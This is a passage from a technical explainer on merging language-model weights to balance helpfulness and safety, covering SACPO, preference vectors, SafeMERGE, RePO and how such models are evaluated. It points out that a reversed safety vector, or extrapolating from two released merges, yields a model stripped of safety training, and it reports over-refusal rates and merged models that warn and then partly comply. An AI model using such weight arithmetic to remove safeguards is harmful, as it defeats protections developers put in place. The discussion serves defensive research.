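| Average of log-probabilities, $q = 0.5$ | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Average of probabilities, $q = 0.5$ | 0.397 | 0.485 | 0.119 | −0.19 |

Averaging two log-probabilities with equal weights is the same as taking the square root of the product of the probabilities. For the three responses, this gives 0.084, 0.371 and 0.091. Dividing each by their sum, 0.546, gives the third row, which matches the model trained directly with $\lambda = 1$.

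The last row shows the result of sending each prompt to one of the two models at random, with equal probability. The harmful answer then appears 40% of the time, because the helpful model still produces it when chosen. Averaging log-probabilities instead keeps a response likely only if it is reasonably likely under both models.

A developer could run both models side by side and average their log-probabilities for each next token, but this doubles the computation for every answer. It doesn't reproduce the formula exactly either, because it normalises after each token instead of once for the whole response. Averaging the weights produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than the original.

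### Why averaging weights only approximates this

A network's log-probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of some response, and let $\Delta = \theta_s-\theta_r$ be the change that the safety step made. To second order, with $\nabla f$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives at $\theta_r$, the merged model has

$$f(\theta_r+q\Delta) \approx f(\theta_r) + q\,\nabla f\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

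while the average of the two models' log-probabilities is

$$(1-q)f(\theta_r)+q f(\theta_s) \approx f(\theta_r) + q\,\nabla f\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}q\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

The two differ by $-\tfrac12 q(1-q)\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$. This error is zero at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ and largest at $q = 0.5$. It also grows with the square of the weight change, so a safety step that moves the weights half as far produces a quarter of the error. A developer should therefore overshoot only enough to clear the threshold comfortably.

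The approximation also requires that the two models start from the same weights. Networks trained from different random starting points can store the same ability in different units, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Wachi and colleagues argue that SACPO suits merging because all its models were trained from the same fine-tuned model. In P-SACPO the two models are especially close, since the safety step began from the helpful model's weights.

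Another weakness of the formula $\lambda = q\bar\lambda$ is that it assumes the overshot model is the exact optimum for $\bar\lambda$. If training stops short of that optimum, the overshot model behaves like one with a smaller multiplier, and every merge made from it has a smaller effective multiplier than the formula gives.

### Merging models trained separately

Ramé and colleagues introduced weight merging for several objectives in 2023 with a method called rewarded soups. They trained a separate model for each reward from the same starting model, then averaged the trained weights with coefficients that add up to one. A developer could merge a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model in the same way. Wachi and colleagues call this baseline naive merging, and it doesn't need the second step of stepwise training.

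The log-probability argument shows the cost. The helpfulness-only model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_H}$ and the safety-only model to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g/\beta_S}$, so their average is

$$\pi_q \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\left((1-q)\,\frac{r}{\beta_H} + q\,\frac{g}{\beta_S}\right)$$

At $q = 0.5$ the merged model has half of the helpfulness training and half of the safety training, so both objectives lose strength. P-SACPO dilutes only the safety step, because both models it merges contain the full helpfulness training. The overshoot compensates for this dilution.

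In the example, merging the helpful model equally with a safety-only model trained at $\lambda = 2$ gives the probabilities (0.089, 0.649, 0.262). The merged model refuses 26% of the time, compared with 17% for P-SACPO's target. It is 2.5 times as likely to give the safe useful answer as to refuse, compared with 4 times with the full helpfulness training.

A developer could compensate by halving both penalties, so that each run overshoots its objective and an equal merge restores both to full strength. But the weights must move further in both runs, which makes the average less accurate, and smaller penalties also magnify errors in the scores.

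### What merging did to the SACPO models

The table shows the win rates Wachi and colleagues measured against Alpaca-7B, with helpfulness before the slash and safety after it. For naive merging they used the helpfulness-only model and the safety-only model trained with $\beta = 0.01$. The paper mislabels the three naive merges as 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Their helpfulness falls and their safety rises in that order, so the table treats them as having increasing shares of the safety model.

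| $q$ | $\lambda = q\bar\lambda$ for P-SACPO | P-SACPO | Naive merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.792 / 0.490 | 0.792 / 0.490 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.798 / 0.545 | 0.816 / 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.787 / 0.651 | 0.759 / 0.617 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.764 / 0.768 | 0.694 / 0.690 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.627 / 0.793 | 0.605 / 0.811 |

The P-SACPO model at $q = 0.75$ has 92% of the overshot model's safety gain but 17% of its helpfulness loss. Moving the last quarter of the way to the overshot model lowers helpfulness by 0.137 and raises safety by 0.025.

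A useful benchmark for merging is to send a random share $q$ of prompts to the overshot model and the rest to the helpful one, which gives average scores on the straight line between the two models. At $q = 0.75$, this method would score 0.668 on helpfulness and 0.717 on safety, and the merged model scores 0.096 and 0.051 higher. The standard errors are about 0.04 and 0.05, so the helpfulness gain is probably real, but the safety gain could be chance. At $q = 0.25$, the merged model is above the line on helpfulness and slightly below it on safety.

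The merged models are consistently more helpful and less safe than models trained with the same nominal multiplier. At $q = 0.5$, nominally $\lambda = 5$, the merged model scores 0.787 for helpfulness and 0.651 for safety, whereas the model trained at $\lambda = 4$ scored 0.685 and 0.805. By safety score alone, the merged models resemble models trained at multipliers of roughly 0.7, 1.6 and 3.3 instead of 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

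The overshot model may explain this, because safety in the sweep stopped improving at $\lambda = 4$. If the overshot model's effective multiplier is only about 4, the formula predicts multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 for the three merges, which is close to what the safety scores suggest.

This does not explain the helpfulness scores. Even the model trained at $\lambda = 1$ scored 0.731, well below the merges at $q = 0.25$ and $q = 0.5$. The safety step may reduce helpfulness more than the objective requires, and averaging with the helpful model may undo part of that loss. Here $q$ gave a poor estimate of $\lambda$, so a developer should treat $q$ as an adjustable setting and judge each merged model by its own scores.

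Wachi and colleagues conclude that P-SACPO works better than naive merging, and it does better on both measures at $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$. At $q = 0.25$, however, naive merging is ahead on both, by 0.018 and 0.043. All these gaps are smaller than two standard errors, so the ranking is uncertain at each value of $q$.

The dilution formula partly predicts this pattern. Naive merging keeps three quarters of the helpfulness training at a share of 0.25 and only one quarter at 0.75, so it should fall further behind as the share rises. The formula also gives both methods the same strength of safety training at each share, and naive merging loses some of the helpfulness training that works against safety. Naive merging should therefore be at least as safe, but at 0.75 its safety score is 0.078 lower. The difference could be noise, or it could come from the error of averaging weights, which is probably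 larger when two models have moved away from their common starting point in different directions.

The published sample answers show a weakness that does not appear in the win rates. When a user asked how to publish someone's private details online, the overshot model only advised against it. The merged model at $q = 0.75$ warned about consent and then listed steps for someone who decides to go ahead, mostly about permission and the law. When asked how to cheat in an exam, the merged model objected and then mentioned precautions against getting caught, although it went on to recommend studying the material and asking a teacher. These answers are milder than the helpful model's, but they still warn and then partly comply, as one would expect from an average of a model that refuses and a model that helps. A few samples cannot show how often this happens.

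### Adding weight changes instead of averaging models

Naive merging loses strength because its coefficients add up to one. A developer can avoid this by adding each model's full change to the starting weights. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_H$ and $\theta_S$ are the models trained for helpfulness and safety, the sum is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + (\theta_H-\theta_0) + (\theta_S-\theta_0)$$

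To first order, this adds $r/\beta_H$ and $g/\beta_S$ to the log-probabilities at full strength, which gives the joint optimum.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, build on this idea. For each objective they run DPO twice from the same starting model, once on the normal pairs and once with the preferred and dispreferred responses swapped. Subtracting the weights of the second model from those of the first gives a "preference vector", and the final model is

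$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_H\,\phi_H + \eta_S\,\phi_S, \qquad \phi = \theta_{+}-\theta_{-}$$

The coefficients $\eta$, one for each objective, replace $q$. Liang and colleagues tried several values on validation data, found that scores peaked near 1, and used 1 for both. A negative coefficient reverses a preference, so anyone with the starting weights and the safety vector can also use the vector to make the model less safe.

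They fine-tuned three open models on the Alpaca instructions and trained the vectors on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares this approach with rewarded soups that use equal weights. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness (before the slash) and harmlessness (after it).

| Model | Rewarded soups | Preference vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.64 / 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.81 / 8.60 | 6.09 / 8.04 |
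| Mistral-7B | 4.90 / 8.70 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

Preference vectors were slightly more helpful and clearly less harmless than rewarded soups. In a small human evaluation, student volunteers ranked the answers of four methods. Preference vectors won 77.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness, while rewarded soups won 38.4% and 58.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the soup refused 18.9% of 817 harmless factual questions, compared with 10.1% for preference vectors, and took 31 hours to train, compared with 4 on the same eight processors.

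Much of this difference may come from the training algorithm rather than the merging method. The soups used reinforcement learning, whereas the vectors used DPO. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors with reinforcement learning, harmlessness improved, but the refusal rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.101 to 0.698.

The models trained on swapped pairs require extra training runs. Without these models, the helpfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 2.00 to 1.45 and its harmlessness score from 3.25 to 1.27, on the scales of the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF work. But swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reward, so to first order, subtracting the swapped model only doubles the size of the change. The comparison used the same coefficients with and without the swapped models, so it doesn't show whether they add information or only make the change larger.

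If the first-order approximation were exact, normal and swapped training would move the weights in opposite directions, and the cosine similarity of the two changes would be −1. Liang and colleagues measured values between −0.47 and −0.71. Weight changes from DPO are therefore only roughly linear in the preferences, which is a reason to expect error from any kind of merging.

Adding more objectives reverses some of the earlier gains. With vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.39 and 3.59. After the researchers added vectors for supportive counselling and honesty, it scored 1.01 and 2.67. Both scores were still well above the starting model's 0.25 and −2.27.

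### Merging only the layers that lost safety

P-SACPO applies the same $q$ to every weight, including those that have little to do with safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only some layers. They address a related problem, in which a developer fine-tunes a safe public model on an ordinary task and it becomes less safe. The developer trains a LoRA component for the task and a second one for safety, on at most 2,500 public examples, and then treats each layer $i$ separately:

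1. Subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned public model. The difference $V^i$ represents what alignment changed in that layer.
2. Project the task update $\Delta W_f^i$ onto the directions of that difference, using the matrix $C^i = V^iV^{i\top}/\lVert V^i\rVert_F$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $\rho^i$ between the update and its projection. A low value means that fine-tuning moved the layer away from the directions that alignment used.
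4. If $\rho^i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace the update with $\alpha\,\Delta W_f^i + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s^i$, where $\Delta W_s^i$ is the safety update. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The table gives results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The number before the slash is accuracy in percent, and the number after it is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts from the DirectHarm test set that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. The fourth column shows a method that adds half of the public model's weights to the fine-tuned model in every layer.

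| Model | Public model | After fine-tuning | Merging all weights | SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

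SafeMERGE removed most of the harm that fine-tuning had caused in the Llama models and made both Qwen models safer than the public versions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Merging all weights lowered Qwen-2.5's accuracy by more than 11 points. That method also used the public model instead of a purpose-trained safety component, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting layers. Varying the threshold $\tau$ is a better test. As Djuhera and colleagues raised $\tau$ and merged more layers, both harmful answers and accuracy fell. Merging as few as eight layers greatly reduced harm.

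SafeMERGE worked best with a safety share of 0.1 to 0.4 and a threshold near 0.7, which merged 28 to 34 LoRA layers. These shares are not comparable to the 0.75 that worked best for P-SACPO, because SafeMERGE repairs a model that was originally safe, whereas P-SACPO starts from one trained only for helpfulness.

Plain linear averaging was the most reliable merging method in the experiments. TIES, a popular but more elaborate method, drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts of sign between models. It worked well for Llama-2 on GSM8K, but in the other seven combinations of model and task it pulled the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, and on Qwen-2.5 accuracy fell to 56.7%.

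In stepwise alignment, a developer could limit dilution by applying $q$ only in layers where helpfulness training moved away from the alignment directions, and keeping the helpful model's weights elsewhere. Djuhera and colleagues tested layer selection on mathematics, medicine and telecommunications tasks, which rarely conflict with safety. Helpfulness training on dangerous prompts conflicts with safety directly, so the helpful model may need a larger correction in more layers.

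### Merging compared with mixing the data

Instead of merging models, a developer could mix the separate datasets and train once. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tested 12 merging methods and 3 ways of mixing data on 10 preference datasets and two families of models, and concluded that merging is generally better.

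RESM, the merging method the paper proposes, beat data mixing by 2 to 5% and other merging methods by 1 to 3%, which suggests that ordinary merging leads data mixing by only a few percent at most. Merging also lets the developer change the balance later without retraining, which a single run on mixed data does not allow.

Yang and colleagues also found that merging more models adds more noise. Preference labels contain errors, and each model's weight change reflects some of them. They merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models, with equal numbers for each objective, and found that filtering the weight changes helped more as the number grew. RESM filters the changes in each layer. It gives more influence to models whose updates contain many unusually large changes, meaning those more than three standard deviations above their row's average. The number of directions it keeps depends on how sparse the updates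 are. P-SACPO merges only two models, so it has less noise to filter. A developer merging separate models for toxicity, bias and privacy would have more reason to use such a method.

### Putting the safety constraint into the merge

The P-SACPO procedure checks safety only after merging. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, put the requirement into the merge itself. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an aligned model and looks for a change $\delta$ to its weights that minimises

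$$\sum_k w_k\,\lVert \delta-\Delta_k\rVert_G^2 \;+\; c_1\,\lVert P_A\,\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2 \;+\; c_2\,\big[\max\{0,\;A_{\min}-A(\delta)\}\big]^2$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the change from the aligned model to specialist model $k$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists. It measures distance with the Fisher information matrix $G$, which penalises changes more heavily in directions where the model's outputs are sensitive. In the paper's two-dimensional example, it penalises a step along the sensitive direction nine times as heavily as an equal step along the other. The second term penalises movement in directions important for alignment, which the projection $P_A$ picks out. The last term applies when the merged model's alignment score $A$ falls below a minimum $A_{\min}$.

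This minimum resembles the threshold $b$ in SACPO, but it applies to the alignment score, which measures how cleanly the model's internal representations separate safe from unsafe prompts. The score doesn't use the model's answers, so it is less noisy than a judge's verdicts on sampled text. A developer with a rule about harmful answers would still have to check that the score tracks how well the model follows the rule.

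Roy and colleagues merged safety-trained models with task specialists in five families of models. They report that AlignMerge improved their alignment measures and matched or outperformed the best specialist on instruction-following, reasoning and helpfulness. It also exceeded its alignment limit less often than SafeMERGE and TIES did.

Their method is motivated by a finding from Hammoud and colleagues (2024) that a single misaligned model can dominate the safety of a merged model while its scores on ordinary tasks barely change. This problem matters for any merge, and P-SACPO always includes such a model because one of its two ingredients is the helpful model. In the SACPO results, the helpful model's influence was strong at low $q$. At $q = 0.25$ the merged model had only 18% of the overshot model's safety gain, and at $q = 0.5$ it had 53%.

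### Choosing the merging ratio

The developer's aim is to find the smallest $q$ that meets the safety threshold, since helpfulness usually falls as $q$ rises. This procedure uses few tests:

1. Overshoot until the safety-realigned model clears the threshold comfortably, but read its answers before using it. Very small penalties can make a model's answers collapse, and a collapsed model is a poor ingredient. In the SACPO sweep, overshooting with a penalty of 0.025 would have been a sensible choice, because 0.01 brought no more safety.
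2. Merge at $q = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75, and test these models together with both endpoints on the same benign and red-team prompts.
3. Find the two neighbouring values between which safety crosses the threshold, and interpolate. With the P-SACPO results and a required safety win rate of 0.70, the crossing falls between 0.5 and 0.75, at about $q = 0.6$.
4. Add a margin for sampling error. One standard error is about 0.05 on 83 prompts, so the developer would aim for 0.75 instead of 0.70, which moves $q$ to about 0.7.
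5. Merge at that value and test it on new prompts. The developer picked $q$ because its neighbours scored well on the old ones, so the old scores tend to be too optimistic.

A finer search over $q$ needs more prompts. Between $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, a step of 0.1 changed safety by about 0.05, which is no larger than the sampling error. With 400 red-team prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and the effects of 0.05 steps in $q$ start to become distinguishable from sampling error.

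If the threshold later changes, a developer who kept both sets of weights only has to merge them again. Releasing several merges is riskier, because all the merges $\theta(q)$ lie on a straight line and anyone with two of them can compute the rest. For example, anyone with the models for $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$ can compute $3\,\theta(0.5)-2\,\theta(0.75)$, which is the helpful model without any safety training. A developer who publishes weights should therefore publish only one merge and neither endpoint.

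### Signs that a merge has failed

Some failures come from the merging code. Before any other test, the developer should merge at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ and check that the outputs match those of the two original models. A LoRA update is the product of two smaller matrices, so code that mistakenly multiplies both by $q$ scales the update by $q^2$, and a merge meant to be at 0.5 ends up at 0.25. The endpoints still look correct, so the developer should also check one merge in between.

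Other failures show in the test results:

- The merged model does no better than the straight line between its endpoints. Sending prompts to the two models at random would then work equally well. The naive merge at a share of 0.75 comes close to this, since it was 0.042 more helpful than its line and 0.041 less safe.
- The merged model is worse than both endpoints at something, such as mathematics or writing fluent text. The two sets of weights are then too far apart to average.
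- Safety jumps up and down as $q$ rises, by more than sampling error can explain.
- Answers to dangerous requests often begin with a warning and then help. A judge that compares whole answers may still prefer them to the starting model's, so someone has to read them.
- Scores on ordinary tasks hold up while refusals of harmful requests fall. A good task score is no evidence of safety after a merge, as the findings of Hammoud and colleagues show.

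If the merged model falls below the line or below both endpoints, the first remedy is a smaller overshoot, since the averaging error grows with the square of the distance between the models. If the problem is responses that warn and then help, a higher $q$ may be enough. When neither works, the developer can return to the helpful model and train the safety step directly at a moderate $\lambda$, using the merges' safety scores to choose a starting value. In the SACPO experiment, the merge at $q = 0.75$ was about as safe as a model trained at $\lambda = 3$ would have been, so a developer who wanted that level of safety would start the new sweep at $\lambda = 3$ instead of the nominal 7.5.

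## Judging the finished model

The constrained problem SACPO aims to solve has two conditions for success. The finished model must meet the safety threshold $b$, and no equally safe model should be clearly more helpful. The final tests have to provide evidence for both, whether the developer set the balance by retraining at several penalties or by merging.

A safety win rate against the starting model doesn't show how often the new model answers harmfully. Suppose the starting model answers half of the red-team prompts harmfully, as Alpaca-7B roughly did in the Safe RLHF evaluation, and a tie counts as half a win. If one new model replaces every harmful answer with a safe one and leaves the rest unchanged, it wins on half the prompts, ties on the other half and scores 0.75. If another makes every answer slightly milder but still helps with the same crimes, it scores 1.0 even though half of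 its answers are still harmful.

Helpfulness win rates have a similar weakness. Two models can both beat the starting model 70% of the time, even though readers would clearly prefer one to the other. To support the second claim, a developer has to compare the model's answers directly with those of rival models that are about as safe. Beating a finite set of rivals can't prove the claim, since a better rival could still refute it, and beating weak rivals provides little evidence for it.

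Wachi and colleagues could have reported an absolute measure of safety. They had instructed GPT-4 to score the safety of each answer from 0 to 10, with harmless answers above 5 and unsafe ones below, so the share of answers above 5 estimates how often the model is safe. Instead they reported win rates, which are relative, and Elo ratings, which are also relative because they fix the starting model at 1000. They never chose a number for $b$ and checked whether a model met it.

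### How strong the lead over Safe RLHF is

The main empirical claim for SACPO is that it beats Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety. The fairest comparison is with beaver-7b v1.0, which Dai and colleagues trained on the same data. That model scored 0.596 for helpfulness and 0.692 for safety.

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 83 red-team prompts, a 95% interval around a win rate of 0.8 runs from about 0.71 to 0.89. The table shows how far several models lead beaver-7b v1.0, with one standard error of the difference, calculated as if the two models' results were independent. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because ties reduce the variance and both models answered the same prompts.

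| Model | Lead in helpfulness | Lead in safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, then DPO, $\beta/\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.126 ± 0.059 | 0.005 ± 0.072 |
| DPO, then DPO, $\beta/\lambda = 0.025$ | 0.089 ± 0.059 | 0.113 ± 0.067 |
| KTO, then DPO, $\beta/\lambda = 0.025$ | 0.129 ± 0.058 | 0.097 ± 0.068 |
| P-SACPO, $q = 0.75$ | 0.168 ± 0.057 | 0.076 ± 0.069 |
| DPO for safety only | 0.009 ± 0.061 | 0.119 ± 0.066 |

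Three of the helpfulness leads exceed two standard errors, but none of the safety leads does. The data therefore support the claim that SACPO can produce a more helpful model than Safe RLHF at a similar level of safety. It is plausible that SACPO's model is also safer, but the data don't prove it.

Eight of the sixteen two-step models scored higher than beaver-7b v1.0 on both measures, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation. But all eight comparisons use the same prompts and the same result for beaver-7b v1.0, so if that model scored unusually low by chance, all eight would look better. Wachi and colleagues also compared many of their own models with only one Safe RLHF model, beaver-7b v1.0. When the best of many models is chosen by its score on the test prompts, that score tends to overstate how good the model is.

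In the last row, a model trained with DPO for safety alone also scored higher than Safe RLHF on both measures, although its helpfulness lead is negligible. SACPO and Safe RLHF differ in their training algorithm as well as in the number of steps, so part of SACPO's lead may come from DPO. The missing joint DPO run would have helped separate the two effects.

Wachi and colleagues present the small standard deviations from repeated judging as statistical support for their claims. For the model at $\beta/\lambda = 0.025$, the standard deviation of the safety win rate was 0.001, about a fortieth of the sampling error. A deviation this small shows that GPT-4 graded consistently, but it could have made the same errors each time.

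The standard deviations leave out the variation between training runs, since Wachi and colleagues trained each setting only once. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, measured this variation for Safe RLHF by training it with three random seeds. Its average safety cost was −2.66 (lower is safer), with a standard error of 0.63. SafeDPO, their own method, had an average cost of −6.23, with a standard error of 0.13. SafeDPO trains in one stage with a loss close to DPO's, so SACPO may vary as little, but they did not train SACPO with three seeds.

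Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that model size is another limit. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and leave open whether the method works as well on much larger ones.

### Why the tests used separate prompts

Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on benign prompts because they thought GPT-4 overrated the helpfulness of safety-trained models on red-team prompts. Benign prompts are also what most users send.

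Kim and colleagues provide independent evidence for that decision. Five screened annotators labelled two answers per model to each of 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test data, and were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. They marked 86.8% of the supervised fine-tuned model's answers as helpful, against 49.9% of SafeDPO's. GPT-4 instead rated SafeDPO as more helpful, with an average score of 8.14 against 4.25 for the fine-tuned model. When a user asked for the best scams, a model trained for helpfulness listed eight kinds of fraud, and GPT-4 scored its helpfulness at 1 or 2 out of 10 under three different sets of instructions. SafeDPO suggested freelancing or starting a business and scored between 8 and 10.

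Both definitions of helpfulness are defensible. A frustrated person who asks how to mistreat a pet may be better served by advice on managing the frustration, and such an answer often counts as helpful under the PKU-SafeRLHF labels. But a helpfulness score that already includes safety can't measure how much helpfulness a model lost in a safety step.

Testing helpfulness only on benign prompts does not show whether the model refuses a dangerous request curtly or offers something useful instead. Benign prompts also rarely sound dangerous enough to reveal over-refusal. Kim and colleagues suggest also comparing helpfulness on risky prompts, but only where both models answered safely.

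Helpfulness can also affect safety scores, even when the judge uses separate prompts for the two. In the SACPO tests, the safety prompt instructed GPT-4 to give higher scores to answers that follow the user's instructions, and to harmless answers that give more helpful information. A fuller answer could therefore get a higher safety score than a shorter one that is equally safe. Asking only whether the answer is harmful would avoid this.

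### When safe answers offset harmful ones

The constraint limits only the average safety score, so a model can satisfy it while giving some harmful answers, even if the judge is perfect. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), and they count SACPO among the methods that have it. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, which correspond to safety scores of 10 and −5. The average score is 2.5, so the model meets a threshold of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

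The average can even rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose that a negative score means a harmful answer, the threshold is 0, and two models each answer 100 prompts:

| Model | Scores | Average score | Harmful answers | Average violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 answers at 3, 30 at −5 | 0.60 | 30% | 1.50 |
| B | 95 answers at 0.1, 5 at −4 | −0.105 | 5% | 0.20 |

Model A passes and model B fails, although A gives six times as many harmful answers. A's safe answers score far above zero, perhaps because it refuses with a long warning, and this offsets its harmful answers. The last column measures only how far harmful answers fall below zero, so safe answers can't offset them, and it ranks the models correctly.

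Peng and colleagues built their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), on that quantity. In the notation used so far, with a threshold of 0, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; R(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max\{0,\,-g(x,y)\}\big]$$

At each training step, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy and uses a cost model to label each one safe or unsafe. It trains the policy to maximize reward on the safe responses, and reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost on the unsafe ones, so making a safe answer safer does not improve the objective. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average constraint even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made the model no safer, but training with the rectified version reduced the number of unsafe answers.

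RePO aims for zero unsafe answers, but no finite $\lambda$ can achieve this, so a developer still has to count the harmful answers that remain. The method also depends on the cost model to set the threshold between safe and unsafe answers correctly for each prompt.

SACPO's DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so a very safe answer to one prompt does not weaken the training on another. But very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones when the developer chooses $\lambda$ or $q$. A developer who accepts the smallest $\lambda$ that brings the average above $b$ may accept a model like model A.

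The simplest correction is to choose $\lambda$ by the share of harmful answers. A developer could also adapt the idea behind RePO to the safety step by treating all safe responses as equally safe. With DPO, this roughly means leaving out pairs in which both responses are safe. PKU-SafeRLHF makes this possible because it labels each response. The change might also reduce needless refusals. In the earlier example, annotators found a refusal slightly safer than a safe useful answer, and the optimal policy refused 64% of the time at $\lambda = 10$. If the two had equal safety scores, the useful answer would remain about four times as likely as the refusal at any $\lambda$. The SACPO experiments did not test this change.

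### How SACPO fares in other researchers' tests

In the most detailed independent test, Kim and colleagues evaluated the SACPO and P-SACPO models that Wachi and colleagues had released, alongside SafeDPO and a Safe RLHF model that Kim's team trained. SafeDPO relabels the helpfulness pairs so that a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and adds a margin to the DPO loss.

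The table combines three tests. The first two used about 800 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test data. In the first, reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers. Helpfulness was scaled so that the supervised fine-tuned model scored 0 and a model trained with DPO for helpfulness alone scored 10. In the second, GPT-4 scored the answers, and an answer counted as safe if its safety score was above 5. The third used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

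| Test | Measure | Safe RLHF | SACPO | P-SACPO | SafeDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward and cost models | Helpfulness | 4.23 | 2.80 | 3.88 | 4.61 |
| Reward and cost models | Safe answers | 89.0% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 7.68 | 7.59 | 7.69 | 8.14 |
| GPT-4 | Safe answers | 96.6% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 100% |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts refused | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
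| XSTest | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.5% | 100% |

SACPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF in every test. It was less helpful according to the reward model and about as helpful according to GPT-4, so it did not repeat its original lead in helpfulness. The two results are compatible because Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on benign prompts, while Kim and colleagues used the dataset's own, often risky, prompts. The Safe RLHF model also had a different starting point, since Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF.

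SACPO and P-SACPO did better on over-refusal, refusing 6 and 3 of the 250 harmless prompts. SafeDPO refused 31 because of its stricter safety. Safe RLHF refused 8, and the difference between it and SACPO could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare answers. It rated SafeDPO safer than SACPO in 74.8% of comparisons and more helpful in 76.0%. When both answers were safe, it rated SafeDPO more helpful in 73.9%. P-SACPO did slightly better against SafeDPO than SACPO did, and Safe RLHF did better than either. The human evaluation did not include SACPO.

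The same results show why a safety threshold must specify the prompt set and the judge. The released SACPO model answered unsafely 3.9% of the time according to GPT-4, 10.4% according to the cost model on the same kind of prompts, and 14% on the unsafe prompts from XSTest. A developer who allowed at most 5% would accept the model after the GPT-4 test but reject it after either of the others.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, used SACPO to train two smaller models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on PKU-SafeRLHF data. They scored the results with the same reward and cost models that Kim and colleagues used. On both models, SACPO, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO were safer than supervised fine-tuning but somewhat less helpful. Their own method did better on both measures. On Llama, they also had DeepSeek-V4 judge the answers, and they describe SACPO's results there as intermediate. They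 report SACPO's results only as points on charts, and they list training settings only for their own method, so a reader cannot tell how well they tuned SACPO.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) takes a joint approach with a fixed penalty on unsafe answers, and it reports a closer comparison. On 1,172 prompts, SACPO gave 922 safe answers and the paper's own method gave 919. Of these, 783 from SACPO and 827 from the other method were also helpful, which is 66.8% and 70.6% of all prompts, a gap of about two standard errors. The paper judged safety with its own cost model, which may favour the method developed with it.

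A method can gain a large advantage when it is scored by models similar to those it was trained against. When Kim and colleagues scored Safe RLHF with reward and cost models nearly identical to the ones used in its training, it appeared far ahead of every other method they scored. The lead disappeared when they used other evaluators.

Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found SACPO safer than a supervised fine-tuned model, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared SACPO only with the paper's own method. SACPO was not the best method overall in any of the three papers. All three teams were proposing competing methods, which gave them a reason to tune their own more carefully than SACPO. The comparisons with fine-tuned models are good evidence that SACPO improves safety, but the three papers are weaker evidence of its exact rank.

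### A checklist

Before running any test, the developer should write down the threshold as a measurable limit, such as "at most 5% harmful answers on this prompt set, according to this judge". The following checks then cover both claims:

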